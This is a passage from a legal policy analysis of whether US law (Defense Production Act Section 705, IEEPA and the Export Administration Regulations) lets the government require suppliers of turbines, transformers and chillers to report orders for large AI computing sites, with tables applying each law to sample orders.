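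Critics could also argue that a recurring report isn't a study. Bullock acknowledges that officials have mostly used Section 705 for one-off assessments that end in a written report, and that BIS planned to collect information indefinitely for purposes that could change. But he finds nothing in the Act that requires a survey to end. Under the 2003 sentence on industry studies, the information power also "includes" such studies, which suggests that they are one use among others. This reading is probably right, though each report would still have to serve the Act's purposes.

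Older disputes over Section 705 do little to settle the matter. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that using it to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into Americans' lives. The government nonetheless used it to assess the AI industry in 1994, and in 2003 Congress made clear that it covers industry studies. Jamie Baker, a former federal judge, predicted in 2021 that using the section on AI companies would cause controversy, though he thought its authority was strong.

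Bullock also cites broader uses of the Act, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis and blocking Chinese purchases of US semiconductor companies. Those actions relied on other parts of the Act. They show that presidents have used it well beyond military production, but they are little evidence of whether it can be used to require recurring reports.

The companies that would have had to report raised no fundamental objection. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and to have more time to answer. OpenAI wanted standardized questions and a limit on how the government could use the answers. Bullock concluded that a lawsuit was unlikely, because the AI developers would probably have to bring it and had already promised to share similar information voluntarily. Equipment suppliers have made no such promise, and their customers may press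 them to resist.

In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, a comment written for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, Chaudhry (2024) proposed that BIS also track large collections of computing hardware through a registry of chips. This is closer to an equipment register than anything in BIS's draft.

### After the revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two months earlier, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished. A proposed rule has no legal force until the agency issues a final version, so it matters little whether BIS also formally withdrew the proposal. Companies normally can't challenge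 a proposed rule in court either.

The revocation ended the instruction to write the rule but left Section 705 and the 2012 delegation to the Commerce Secretary unchanged. BIS could propose recurring reports again without a new AI order, as long as the Act is in force. That would reverse policy, though, because Trump's 2026 order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary oversight.

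The administration has since become more interested in mandatory reports. In October 2026, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to recommend how the government should oversee AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. A day after that report, the group's chair, Jay Clayton, said that establishing how AI companies report incidents was a central priority. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026) reports that the group is considering making such reports mandatory. Its recommendations are due in February 2027, about two months after the Defense Production Act is set to expire. Even if incident reports became mandatory, they would cover what AI systems did and would not identify who had ordered a turbine.

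### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of its AI system, Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). Courthouse News' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reported that some experts said such a use would be unprecedented and could lead to legal challenges.

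An analysis in Lawfare, a national security law site, concluded that Hegseth was probably threatening to use the power to compel under Title I of the Defense Production Act, whereas Biden had used only the power to collect information. The analysis argued that Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to claim that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but did not make every demand on an AI company lawful. Another Lawfare article considered whether the president could require companies to submit AI models for vetting. It quickly dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act, leaving the Defense Production Act as the main possible legal basis.

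The Pentagon then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. In August, Judge Rita Lin blocked the label. She noted that Hegseth's proposal to use the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, which contradicted the claim that it was a threat (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). Anthropic also had a narrower case pending in a federal appeals court in Washington over a different rule (WYSO, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026). In September, an appeals court upheld the company's blacklisting from military contracts (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The rulings concerned the blacklisting and offer little guidance on Section 705.

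### A version for equipment suppliers

The table below rewrites BIS's draft for suppliers of heavy electrical equipment.

| Clause | 2024 proposal for AI developers | Version for equipment suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US persons who train large models or acquire large clusters | US persons who make, import or broker the equipment |
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations for a model or 10²⁰ per second for a cluster | Every large turbine; for other equipment, an order above a set size unless the buyer certifies a non-AI use |
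| Period covered | The past quarter and plans for the next six months | Every undelivered order and paid reservation |
| First notice | The planned activity | Buyer, equipment, delivery date and site address, if known |
| Follow-up questions | Training, model weights, red-team results and other risks | Buyer's owner, expected user, and changes to the site or schedule |
| Deadlines for answers | 30, 14 and 7 days | The same |
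| When reporting stops | After seven quarters with nothing to report | After the supplier has delivered its last covered order |

The definition of who must report needs few changes. It would cover the American makers in sample orders 1 and 3. For order 2, it would cover a US importer of the Korean transformer, even if the importer were the project company. It would not cover the German manufacturers in orders 4 and 5, and their American subsidiaries would report only their own sales.

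In 2024 BIS certified that its proposal would not significantly affect small businesses because only well-resourced technology companies could cross the thresholds. BIS couldn't use the same reasoning for a rule that included equipment brokers and small switchgear firms. It might have to analyze the burden on them or exempt those below a certain size, but an exemption would leave a gap in the register.

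The clause that triggers reporting is the hardest to adapt to equipment suppliers, because a turbine maker does not know what its buyer will compute, while an AI developer knows what it plans to train. BIS's draft borrowed a definition of "knowledge" from the export rules but did not use the word in any of the reporting duties, because developers were reporting on themselves. An equipment rule would need a knowledge requirement or a presumption in its place.

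BIS's November 2026 rule on AI chip exports presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data center won't provide information about its customers, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An equipment rule could use a similar presumption, requiring a supplier to report a large order as AI-related if the buyer refused to say what it was for. But the chip rule relies on export law, and Section 705 doesn't expressly require anyone to question their customers. Because Section 705 covers record-keeping, BIS could instead require suppliers to keep a buyer's certificate on file. It could also demand the certificate directly from the buyer.

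BIS would also have to replace the computing thresholds with megawatts. A cluster of H100s would need about 170 megawatts to reach the order's computing threshold, but a cluster of chips four years newer would need only about 26 megawatts if efficiency kept improving 1.6-fold a year. A 100-megawatt trigger would therefore miss some clusters that the 2024 rule would have covered.

BIS would have to drop the questions about model weights and red-team tests, because a supplier can't answer them. A supplier can use its order file to answer questions about the buyer, the delivery date and usually the site. BIS should require the site address in the first notice, not leave it to follow-up questions as the 2024 proposal did with cluster locations.

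BIS would also need a different legal justification, because the government's need for safe and reliable AI models isn't a reason to collect turbine orders. Availability is a stronger justification, because the same factories supply military bases. Turbines are also tangible goods, which largely resolves Mehra's objection that the Act is about such goods. But she argues that the Act doesn't cover shortages confined to one industry or region unless they have wider consequences for national defense, so BIS would need evidence that data center orders were delaying equipment needed elsewhere.

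Reviving the 2024 proposal to make cluster owners report could provide some of the information that suppliers lack. Its six-month planning window would have to be longer, and BIS would have to define when a company starts "developing" a cluster. If development starts with construction, owners would report a site like Abilene up to two and a half years before it opens. If it starts when the chips arrive, they might report it only months before. A supplier could report a large turbine order years earlier, and BIS could later check that report against the owners' reports. A 500-megawatt order with no matching cluster might be for an ordinary power station, but BIS would have a reason to ask the buyer.

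## The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) expressly lets the president demand sworn reports from companies. It has no expiry date, and its fines rise with the value of the transaction, so in these respects it is a better basis for a supplier reporting duty than the Defense Production Act. But the president can use it only against a threat from abroad, and its main powers cover only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. If an American company buys an American turbine for a site in Texas, the sale will usually fall outside the Act.

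### From a foreign threat to an agency rule

The president can use the act's economic powers only to deal with an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or largely from outside the United States. He must first declare a national emergency over that threat under the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

The president usually invokes the act through an executive order that declares the emergency, describes the restricted transactions and puts a department in charge of writing regulations. For example, President Trump issued Executive Order 14421, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (White House, 2026), in August 2026. He found that foreign supply of grid equipment was a threat, declared an emergency, prohibited certain purchases and gave the Energy Department 120 days to publish rules.

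The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before using the Act's powers. He must also report to Congress immediately when he uses them and at least every six months afterward, but he doesn't need its approval.

A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents renew most of them routinely. The notes in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* list 19 renewals in a row, from 2004 to 2022, for an emergency over Zimbabwe. The oldest emergency still in force dates from the Iranian hostage crisis. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution. A reporting rule under IEEPA could therefore last for decades, though any later president could end it by ending the emergency.

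The Act requires a foreign threat, which limits the AI risks it can address. A president could plausibly argue that a foreign government might sabotage imported transformers, or that foreign customers might rent American computers to prepare cyberattacks. A president worried that an American company would train a dangerous model in Texas would struggle to identify a foreign source for the threat.

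### The power to demand reports

The reporting clause, 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(2), lets the president require "any person" to keep full records and provide "complete information" under oath. He can ask about any transaction the Act lets him investigate, regulate or prohibit, and about any property in which a foreign country or national has or had an interest. He can also demand contracts, letters and account books.

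The clause covers a transaction "before, during, or after" its completion, so an agency could require a report when a buyer reserves a production slot and updates later. Another section lets the president issue the regulations needed to use these powers. Together, these provisions support a standing reporting rule more firmly than Section 705 does, because the agency would not have to present a permanent register as an industry study.

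The reporting clause begins "In exercising the authorities granted by paragraph (1)", which lets the president regulate or prohibit foreign-linked transactions. A supplier could argue that an agency therefore may not collect reports for their own sake. The government would answer that "investigate" is the first power listed in paragraph (1), so an investigation of foreign-linked turbine purchases is enough. The government's reading seems better, as long as the investigation concerns the declared threat.

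The Act also protects a supplier from liability for anything it does in good faith reliance on the Act, so a customer couldn't successfully sue it for breaking a non-disclosure agreement by filing a required report.

Unlike Section 705, the reporting clause has no confidentiality rule of its own, so the Energy Department could more easily share a list of turbine imports with officials who work on AI, although other federal laws still protect trade secrets. Suppliers would probably press for a promise of confidentiality in the regulations.

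The maximum civil fine is $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $1 billion turbine order, that could mean $2 billion, compared with $10,000 under Section 705. A supplier that made a lawful sale but failed to report it could argue that the sale wasn't the basis of the violation, so the $250,000 limit applied. Willful violations are crimes, and an individual faces up to 20 years in prison.

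### What counts as a foreign interest

The Act covers property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has "any interest". It sets no minimum size for the interest and doesn't require the country to be hostile, so a German or Korean company's interest counts as much as a Chinese company's. The Act lets the president define its terms by regulation. The Treasury Department, which runs most US sanctions, typically defines "interest" to mean an interest of any nature, direct or indirect.

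Sample order 2, the Korean transformer bound for Texas, is an easy case. The Korean maker owns the transformer until the sale is complete and has a contractual right to payment. The Act names importation, and the importer and the project company are both in the United States. An agency could require either of them to report the order. It should ask at the import stage, because a US dealer might buy the transformer, pay in full and resell it to the campus, and that resale might involve no foreign interest.

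In sample order 1 the maker, the buyer and the site are all American, and nothing in it meets the condition. The government's best argument relies on the last words of the reporting clause, which allow demands for information "otherwise necessary to enforce" the president's powers. Officials can't know whether a project company has foreign owners without asking, so they might require turbine makers to get a short certificate from every buyer about foreign interests and to report the orders that have them. A court might accept that, but it would be less likely to accept full reports on orders with no foreign interest, because the agency would be using an enforcement power to regulate sales that Congress left out of the Act.

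#### A foreign shareholder

If a foreign investment fund owns part of the Texas project company, then under ordinary company law the fund owns shares and the company owns the turbine. But Treasury's usual definition of an interest in property includes indirect interests, and Treasury already treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons own half or more of it. A fund that owned most of the project company would therefore give the government a good case that there is a foreign interest in the turbine.

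A foreign fund's 2% stake in a company would give an agency a weak basis for using the Act. Almost every large listed company has some foreign shareholders, so if any foreign share were enough, the foreign-interest condition would exclude few large purchases in the American economy. An agency would do better to set a minimum ownership share in its regulations.

The seller could also be the one with a foreign owner. Siemens Energy, for example, has a transformer plant in Charlotte, North Carolina. The plant's German parent would have an indirect interest in each transformer built there until the buyer paid for it. Under Treasury's definition, a sale from Charlotte to Texas would be covered even though the transformer never leaves the country.

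#### A foreign tenant

If a wholly American project company rents its computers to a foreign AI developer, the contract gives the developer an interest in the computing service and perhaps in the building, but not normally in the facility's turbine, unless the developer helped pay for the turbine or has a right to buy it.

Timing makes this harder still, because the turbine maker may file its report before there is a tenant, as with Chevron's turbines. The project company could report the tenant later, and the lease itself would be a transaction with a foreign interest. The project company would therefore be the right one to report, rather than the turbine maker.

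#### Foreign-made parts

Finally, suppose the turbine contains blades from Japan. Importing the blades is a covered transaction, so an agency could ask the turbine maker about them. Once the maker has paid for the blades and installed them, the Japanese company normally has no remaining interest in the turbine. The blades' origin is not enough by itself, because the Act's coverage depends on who has an interest in the property. A continuing arrangement, such as a maintenance contract with a foreign firm or a license for its control software, would give the government a better argument.

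The prohibition applies to "foreign-produced" equipment, which the order defines as an article not manufactured, produced or assembled in the United States. A turbine assembled in the United States appears to fall outside that definition even if some of its parts are foreign. Agencies may read the order more broadly, however. Mondaq's *Executive Order 14421* (2026) advises companies to check the origin of their components wherever the final product is made, because the order mentions critical components and software from certain foreign suppliers.

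### The orders on transformers and turbines

Trump had already used IEEPA for this kind of equipment in his first term. On May 1, 2020, he signed Executive Order 13920, *Executive Order on Securing the United States Bulk-Power System*. It concerned the high-voltage transmission network and the power generation that keeps it reliable, but not local distribution.

The equipment list covered much of what an AI site needs, but not chillers. It included substation transformers, generation turbines, high-voltage circuit breakers and backup generators, according to *Grid Security Redux* (2026), the law firm Foley & Lardner's comparison of the 2020 and 2026 orders.

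The 2020 order prohibited anyone under US jurisdiction from acquiring, importing, transferring or installing such equipment if the transaction met several conditions. A foreign country or national had to have an interest in the property, though an interest in the supply contract was enough. The Energy Secretary also had to determine that a "foreign adversary" owned, controlled or directed the supplier and that the transaction posed an undue risk. The order defined a foreign adversary as a foreign government or person engaged in a long-term pattern, or serious instances, of conduct significantly adverse to US or allied security.

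The Energy Department had 150 days to write rules. In October 2020, after the deadline had passed, an official said a proposal would come later that fall, according to POWER's *ISO-RTO Council* page. In December the department issued a much narrower measure, the *Prohibition Order Securing Critical Defense Facilities* (2021), published in the Federal Register the following month. The order named only China as an adversary. It applied only to utilities that supplied critical defense facilities and had received notice from the department, as Foley & Lardner explain. It would not have affected a private AI campus buying a Korean transformer.

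According to Energy Central's *Trump Executive Order on Securing the Bulk Power Grid Halts…and Catches Fire*, President Biden suspended the 2020 order for 90 days on his first day in office in January 2021, and the Energy Department revoked the December 2020 prohibition that April. T&D World's *Trump Blocks Some Foreign-Made Grid Equipment in US, Citing National Emergency* reports that Biden later revoked the 2020 order too and turned to the Defense Production Act to increase transformer production. The prohibition was in place too briefly to show how a court would read the foreign-interest condition.

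Executive Order 14421, which some early commentary calls 14420 because of a numbering change, revives the 2020 approach. It replaces the category of foreign adversaries with "Covered Foreign Entities", chiefly countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, and companies under their control. The Energy Secretary can add others whose conduct harms US national security or foreign policy. He can also impose conditions on equipment already installed, including requirements to identify or replace it.

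The order does not require suppliers to report their customers, but it authorizes the Energy Secretary to use "all other powers granted to the President by IEEPA", including the reporting clause. The department could therefore add a reporting duty to its rules without a new executive order. The department must also recommend ways to inventory risky equipment, an instruction that Foley & Lardner note was missing in 2020. An inventory of foreign transformers and turbines would list some of the equipment that AI sites buy.

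The rules are due by December 24, 2026. On September 9, the department published a request for information, which Mayer Brown's *Department Of Energy Issues Request For Information* (2026) describes as the first step in the rulemaking. According to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), the department asked how to identify foreign ownership, trace supply chains and design license applications. If companies need a license to buy certain equipment, the department could require each application to name the buyer and the site.

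Officials could defend asking where a transformer will be installed by pointing to the order's purpose, because the risk from a compromised transformer depends on what it supplies. The order cites the growth of data centers and AI as a reason the country depends more on reliable electricity. South Korea is not under a US arms embargo, so the transformer in order 2 would not normally be prohibited. The department could still ask its importer whether any critical component came from China and where the transformer would go.

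The order would miss some of the equipment used at AI sites. A turbine that powers a campus with no grid connection may not be part of the bulk-power system. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, pointed out to its members that the order also excludes items that are not on its list or that have broader uses unrelated to its security concerns, which leaves out chillers. An order meant to find AI sites would have to define equipment by its use at large computing sites instead of its role in the grid, and it would need a foreign threat that fits that purpose.

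Equipment makers have not opposed the order outright. NEMA, the electrical manufacturers' trade association, said it shared the goal of protecting the grid, according to T&D World. But Trabish (2026), in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*, reported that companies objected to restrictions based on where equipment comes from rather than what it can do.

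### The cloud customer proposal

The other precedent, Executive Order 13984, concerns customers. Trump signed it on January 19, 2021, the day before he left office. *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers (IaaS)* (Hayes, Tremaine and colleagues, 2021) explains that the order relied on an emergency President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyberattacks. A president can therefore create a new reporting duty under an earlier emergency if the threat is the same.

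The order required the Commerce Secretary to propose rules for US companies that rent out servers and storage over the internet. These companies would have to verify the identity of foreign customers who opened or kept an account. The rules had to set minimum standards for these checks, including which documents a company would need.

The Commerce Department took three years to propose a rule. Its proposal, published on January 29, 2024, cited Executive Order 13984 and Biden's AI order, Executive Order 14110, and traced their authority to IEEPA (Commerce Department, 2024). According to Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the rule would have required US providers and their foreign resellers to identify customers, monitor their activity and report to the government.

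Providers would also have had to report transactions with foreign persons that could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty covered providers that knew of such a transaction, and willful blindness counted as knowledge. Suppliers of turbines and transformers would have the same incentive not to ask questions. A rule could deal with it as the proposal did, by requiring them to check who their customers are and to report even if they ignored signs of what those customers were doing.

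The Commerce Department's approach to cloud providers is useful support for the foreign tenant variation. The department considered a foreign customer's account enough to require a report, even though the provider, its servers and the building could all be American. The approach also supports asking every turbine buyer for a certificate, because a cloud provider can't find its foreign customers without checking the others too. But cloud providers deal with their customers directly. A turbine maker sells to a project company, which may later rent computers to the foreign developer, so the maker is one step further from the person the government wants to identify.

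The proposal never took effect, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) lists it as not finalized. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order, he removed the instruction behind the reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department could still finish the customer-identification rules. Because no cloud provider has had to comply with the proposal, it is evidence of how the department reads IEEPA but not of what a court would allow.

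### What the tariff ruling means for reports

The Supreme Court has since narrowed the Act. In 2025 Trump used IEEPA to impose two sets of tariffs. The first, a response to drug trafficking, began at 25% on most goods from Canada and Mexico and 10% on most goods from China. The second, a response to trade deficits, set tariffs of at least 10% on imports from every trading partner. Small businesses and 12 states sued.

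On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts wrote the opinion, and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson joined its central reasoning. Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented.

The government had relied on the president's power to "regulate" importation. The majority replied that the Act lists nine powers over foreign-linked property, none of which mentions tariffs or duties. When Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it says so and sets limits. The government couldn't name any other law in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. The Act also lets the president regulate exports, which the Constitution forbids taxing, so the government's reading would have made part of the Act unconstitutional.

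Roberts also argued that, under the major questions doctrine, Congress must speak clearly when it hands over a power of such economic and political importance. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) notes that only Gorsuch and Barrett joined him on this. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the text settled the case. In the same part of his opinion, Roberts refused to exempt emergency laws from the doctrine and, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme court strikes down tariffs* (2026), suggested that courts should be skeptical when a president uses an alleged emergency to take over powers reserved for Congress.

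The ruling helps the case for requiring reports because the Act explicitly mentions them. The majority inferred that Congress had not granted the power to impose tariffs because the Act doesn't use the word. By the same reasoning, a paragraph that mentions records, sworn reports and contracts is strong evidence that Congress did grant the power to demand them. Reports also raise no revenue, so they don't involve the taxing power, which Congress guards most closely. Reporting requirements aren't new either, since Treasury's sanctions rules have long required companies to report property they have blocked.

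A supplier could still use the ruling against a broad reporting rule. The Court's summary of the opinion describes the nine powers as ways to sanction foreign actors or control "domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". An American company isn't engaged in foreign commerce when it sells a turbine in Texas to another American company. The majority also refused to give "regulate" its widest dictionary meaning, and a court might likewise read "any interest" narrowly if an agency relied on a handful of foreign shareholders. If a rule used an emergency over grid sabotage mainly to locate AI sites, a supplier could cite Roberts's warning about emergencies, though only three justices endorsed it.

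The case for requiring reports is stronger when the equipment is imported or the buyer is foreign. The majority's focus on the text favors the government in those cases, and the dissenters read the president's powers under the Act more broadly than the majority did. The supplier's objections are strongest against a rule that covers every domestic order.

### The sample orders

The table applies the Act to the five sample orders and the three variations on order 1.

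| Sample order | Who could have to report | Strength of the legal case |
|---|---|---|
| 1: US turbine to Texas, all parties American | The maker, but probably only to collect ownership certificates | Weak |
| 1, with a foreign majority owner | The project company and the maker | Good |
| 1, with a foreign tenant | The project company | Good for the lease, weak for the turbine |
| 1, with foreign-made parts | The importer of the parts | Strong for the parts, weak for the turbine |
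| 2: Korean transformer to Texas | The importer or the project company | Strong |
| 3: US chillers to the United Arab Emirates | The US maker | Strong, if the emergency covers chillers |
| 4: German transformer to Sweden | The maker's US affiliate, if it took part in the sale | Very weak |
| 5: German turbine to Malaysia | The maker's US affiliate, if it took part in the sale | Very weak |

Order 3 involves a foreign buyer and an export from the United States, so it easily meets the foreign-interest condition. The president would still need to declare a threat that chillers in the Emirates could contribute to, such as foreign development of dangerous AI systems. Export licensing rules may be a simpler way to get information about the same sale.

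Orders 4 and 5 involve plenty of foreign interests but have little connection to the United States. The Act covers persons and property under US jurisdiction, which does not extend to the German makers or their goods in these sales. An American subsidiary could have to report any part it played in the sales, though it may have played none.

An IEEPA rule would therefore work best for imported equipment and foreign buyers. It could cover turbines that Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries ship to the United States, and perhaps transformers that foreign-owned companies make there. It would probably not cover sales to American buyers by GE Vernova, which has the largest backlog of the three main turbine makers.

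## The Export Administration Regulations

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already make American exporters file data on most large shipments, keep their order files for five years, and apply for a license when the product, the customer or the intended use requires one. BIS issues them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which requires no declared emergency and, unlike the Defense Production Act, has no expiry date. For equipment sold abroad, such as the American chillers in sample order 3, a reporting duty could build on this paperwork. But the rules do little to cover domestic sales, and exporters make the standard filing when the equipment ships, which can be years after the order.

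### Goods and movements under the EAR

Goods are "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over them. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the rules, that includes everything in the United States, US-origin goods anywhere in the world, and some foreign goods that contain US parts or depend on US technology. Jurisdiction doesn't depend on how sensitive a product is, so an office chair and a transformer in an Ohio factory are both subject to the EAR.

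Most of these goods don't need an export license. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive products by their technical features, and labels everything else under its jurisdiction EAR99. Ordinary power transformers, industrial gas turbines, switchgear and building chillers are normally EAR99. Turbine makers have to check more carefully because the list covers aircraft engines, from which some small power turbines derive, and the technology for making certain turbine blades, even where the finished turbine is EAR99.

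EAR99 goods can still need a license because of an embargo, the recipient or the end use, according to an export guide from RPI, an engineering university in New York State. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a case in which a license was needed because of the recipients. A California company sold about $400,000 worth of brushes, through distributors, to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that trigger a license requirement. The company agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended.

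The EAR regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country, such as when one Emirati campus sells its American chillers to another.

Selling a turbine from Ohio to Texas is not an export, reexport or in-country transfer. Part 734 expressly excludes shipments within the United States and its territories, and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. The turbine is subject to the EAR before and after the sale, but the sale is not a regulated movement, even if the Texas buyer is foreign-owned. However, the rules treat releasing technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export. Showing a foreign engineer in Ohio the design of a listed turbine blade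 could therefore require a license, even though selling her employer the whole turbine for use in Texas would not.

### What exporters already disclose

**Export filings.** Exporters must submit Electronic Export Information, a customs and statistical filing, under Census Bureau rules. The duty generally applies when goods of one type in a shipment are worth more than $2,500, so it covers heavy electrical equipment. The filing identifies the US seller, the ultimate consignee, the destination country, the port and the carrier. It also describes the goods and gives their quantity, weight and value.

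The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that receives the shipment, which may be the end user, a construction contractor or a dealer. The exporter also classifies the consignee as a direct consumer, a government entity, a reseller, or other or unknown. The form has no field for the site's power capacity or for the company that will run its computers. Most shipments to Canada that don't need a license are exempt from filing, so exporting American chillers to a Canadian AI campus normally wouldn't require a US export filing.

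A company that files late faces a penalty of up to $1,740 a day, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm. That is tiny compared with the price of a turbine, but an exporter usually can't load its cargo onto a ship without proof of filing.

**License applications.** Under BIS's *Part 736*, a company can export without a license unless the rules specifically require one, so BIS receives no application for most of this equipment. BIS learns much more from an application than from an export filing, because the applicant names the purchaser, the consignees and the end user, and describes the specific end use. Under BIS's *Part 748*, the process also includes certifications by the applicant and the consignee. For some transactions, the purchaser and consignee must also sign a statement describing what they will do with the goods.

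Under the penalties section of the U.S. Code, anyone who has made a statement to the Commerce Department about a license must report any material change immediately on learning of it. If an exporter described a campus as an ordinary cloud facility and then learned that an AI developer would rent it, the exporter would probably have to tell BIS. A supplier reporting duty would need a similar update rule.

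Part 762 of the EAR requires companies to keep records of their exports for five years and produce them when BIS asks. These include contracts, correspondence, notes and invitations to bid, so they can go back to a customer's first inquiry. The five years run from the export or from certain later events, such as a reexport the company knows about. If an American turbine ships abroad five years after it was ordered, the maker must keep the contract for ten years after signing it. BIS can therefore get good information about an old export order, but only if it already has a reason to ask.

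**Special reports.** Part 743 contains the EAR's closest equivalent to a standing reporting rule. The contents list in BIS (2020) includes a section on conventional arms, under which exporters report certain weapons shipments so that the United States can meet its commitments to share arms-transfer data with other countries. Another section covers notices to Congress about some firearms exports. In January 2025 BIS added a requirement that chip factories report some of the advanced chips they make for outside designers. None of these reports covers transformers, turbines or chillers.

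The conventional arms report is the most useful precedent for an AI agreement between governments. Companies report individual shipments to their own government, which uses the data to meet an international commitment. If the United States agreed with other countries to share information about large computing sites, BIS could add a section on heavy electrical equipment to Part 743 for the same purpose. The Act's policy section (U.S. Code, 2021) lists carrying out international agreements as one reason to control exports.

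### Adding a duty by rule

BIS would have a good statutory basis for requiring reports on exports of heavy electrical equipment. The Act directs the Commerce Secretary to "require and obtain such information" from US and foreign persons as is necessary to carry it out, according to the U.S. Code. Another provision makes it unlawful to disobey a reporting requirement in the EAR, which would make little sense if BIS couldn't impose one.

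The 2018 Act is less explicit about reports than the 1979 export law it replaced, but the change in wording is weak evidence against a reporting rule. The 1979 law let officials "require such reports" as well as obtain information (U.S. Code, 2017), and a supplier could argue that Congress dropped those words on purpose. However, the 2018 Act directs BIS to design its "reporting requirements" to reduce costs, so Congress evidently expected BIS to have some.

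The harder question is whether the reports would serve a purpose the Act allows. Its policy section permits export controls only to the extent necessary to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential, or to further US foreign policy significantly. BIS could argue that large AI sites abroad have military value and that it can't decide which of them need controls without knowing where they are. Exporters could reply that a chiller adds nothing distinctive to a foreign military and that Daikin will sell the customer a similar one. The same section says that unilateral controls on goods widely available from other countries are generally less effective. This is a good argument against a license requirement but a weaker one against a reporting rule, which would leave the exporter free to make the sale.

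BIS could tie the reporting deadline to the order instead of the shipment, for example 30 days after the exporter accepts an order or sells a production slot. An exporter might object that no export has happened yet and that the customer may still cancel. The government would answer that BIS has to learn about a planned export early enough to decide whether to require a license. That is a reasonable reading of "necessary", and BIS already makes license applicants describe shipments that haven't happened yet.

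The procedure would be quick because the Act exempts export rules from ordinary rulemaking, though BIS would first have to notify two congressional committees and explain its reasons.

#### Penalties and confidentiality

The Act's maximum civil fine is $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed amount to $374,474 by January 2025 (BIS, *Penalties*). It did not rise in 2026 because the White House budget office canceled that year's adjustments (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Willful violations carry criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

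As under IEEPA, an exporter could argue that only the fixed amount applies to a failure to report a lawful sale. BIS can also bar a company from exporting. For GE Vernova, which sells turbines worldwide, that threat would probably matter more than a fine of $374,474.

The confidentiality clause in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section requires BIS to withhold companies' reports and license applications from the public unless the secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. But the Act expressly allows BIS to share licensing and enforcement information, case by case, with federal agencies that have no role in enforcing export controls. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act has no such provision, so the government would have a clearer right to give its AI staff a list of chiller exports than a list of domestic turbine orders. The clause is less clear about whether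 BIS may show individual reports to a foreign government.

### Adding a duty by letter

BIS can also notify a single company that certain exports need a license. The Act provides for these notices, and several sections of the EAR allow them for particular risks. An official can give the notice by phone if written notice follows within two working days. The company must then stop the export, including any shipment already on its way, until it has a license. BIS (2008) adopted the wording on goods in transit, which covers products not on the control list.

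BIS has used such letters for ordinary goods. In 2025 it told American exporters, including Enterprise Products, that they needed licenses to ship ethane, a raw material for plastics, to China. It withdrew the requirement within weeks.

Such a letter doesn't order the company to report anything. BIS gets its information from the license application that follows, and a company that gives up the sale files no application. BIS also sends these letters only to companies it chooses, about customers it already suspects. A letter could stop a shipment of transformers to a known site, or make the seller explain it, but it is a poor way to find sites BIS doesn't know about.

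### The supercomputer rule

BIS (2022) introduced a control on certain items for supercomputers in China. The EAR define a supercomputer by its computing power and size, and about 3,000 H100 chips packed closely together would qualify. Large AI sites far exceed that threshold, so the rule looks like a ready-made way to require information about their equipment.

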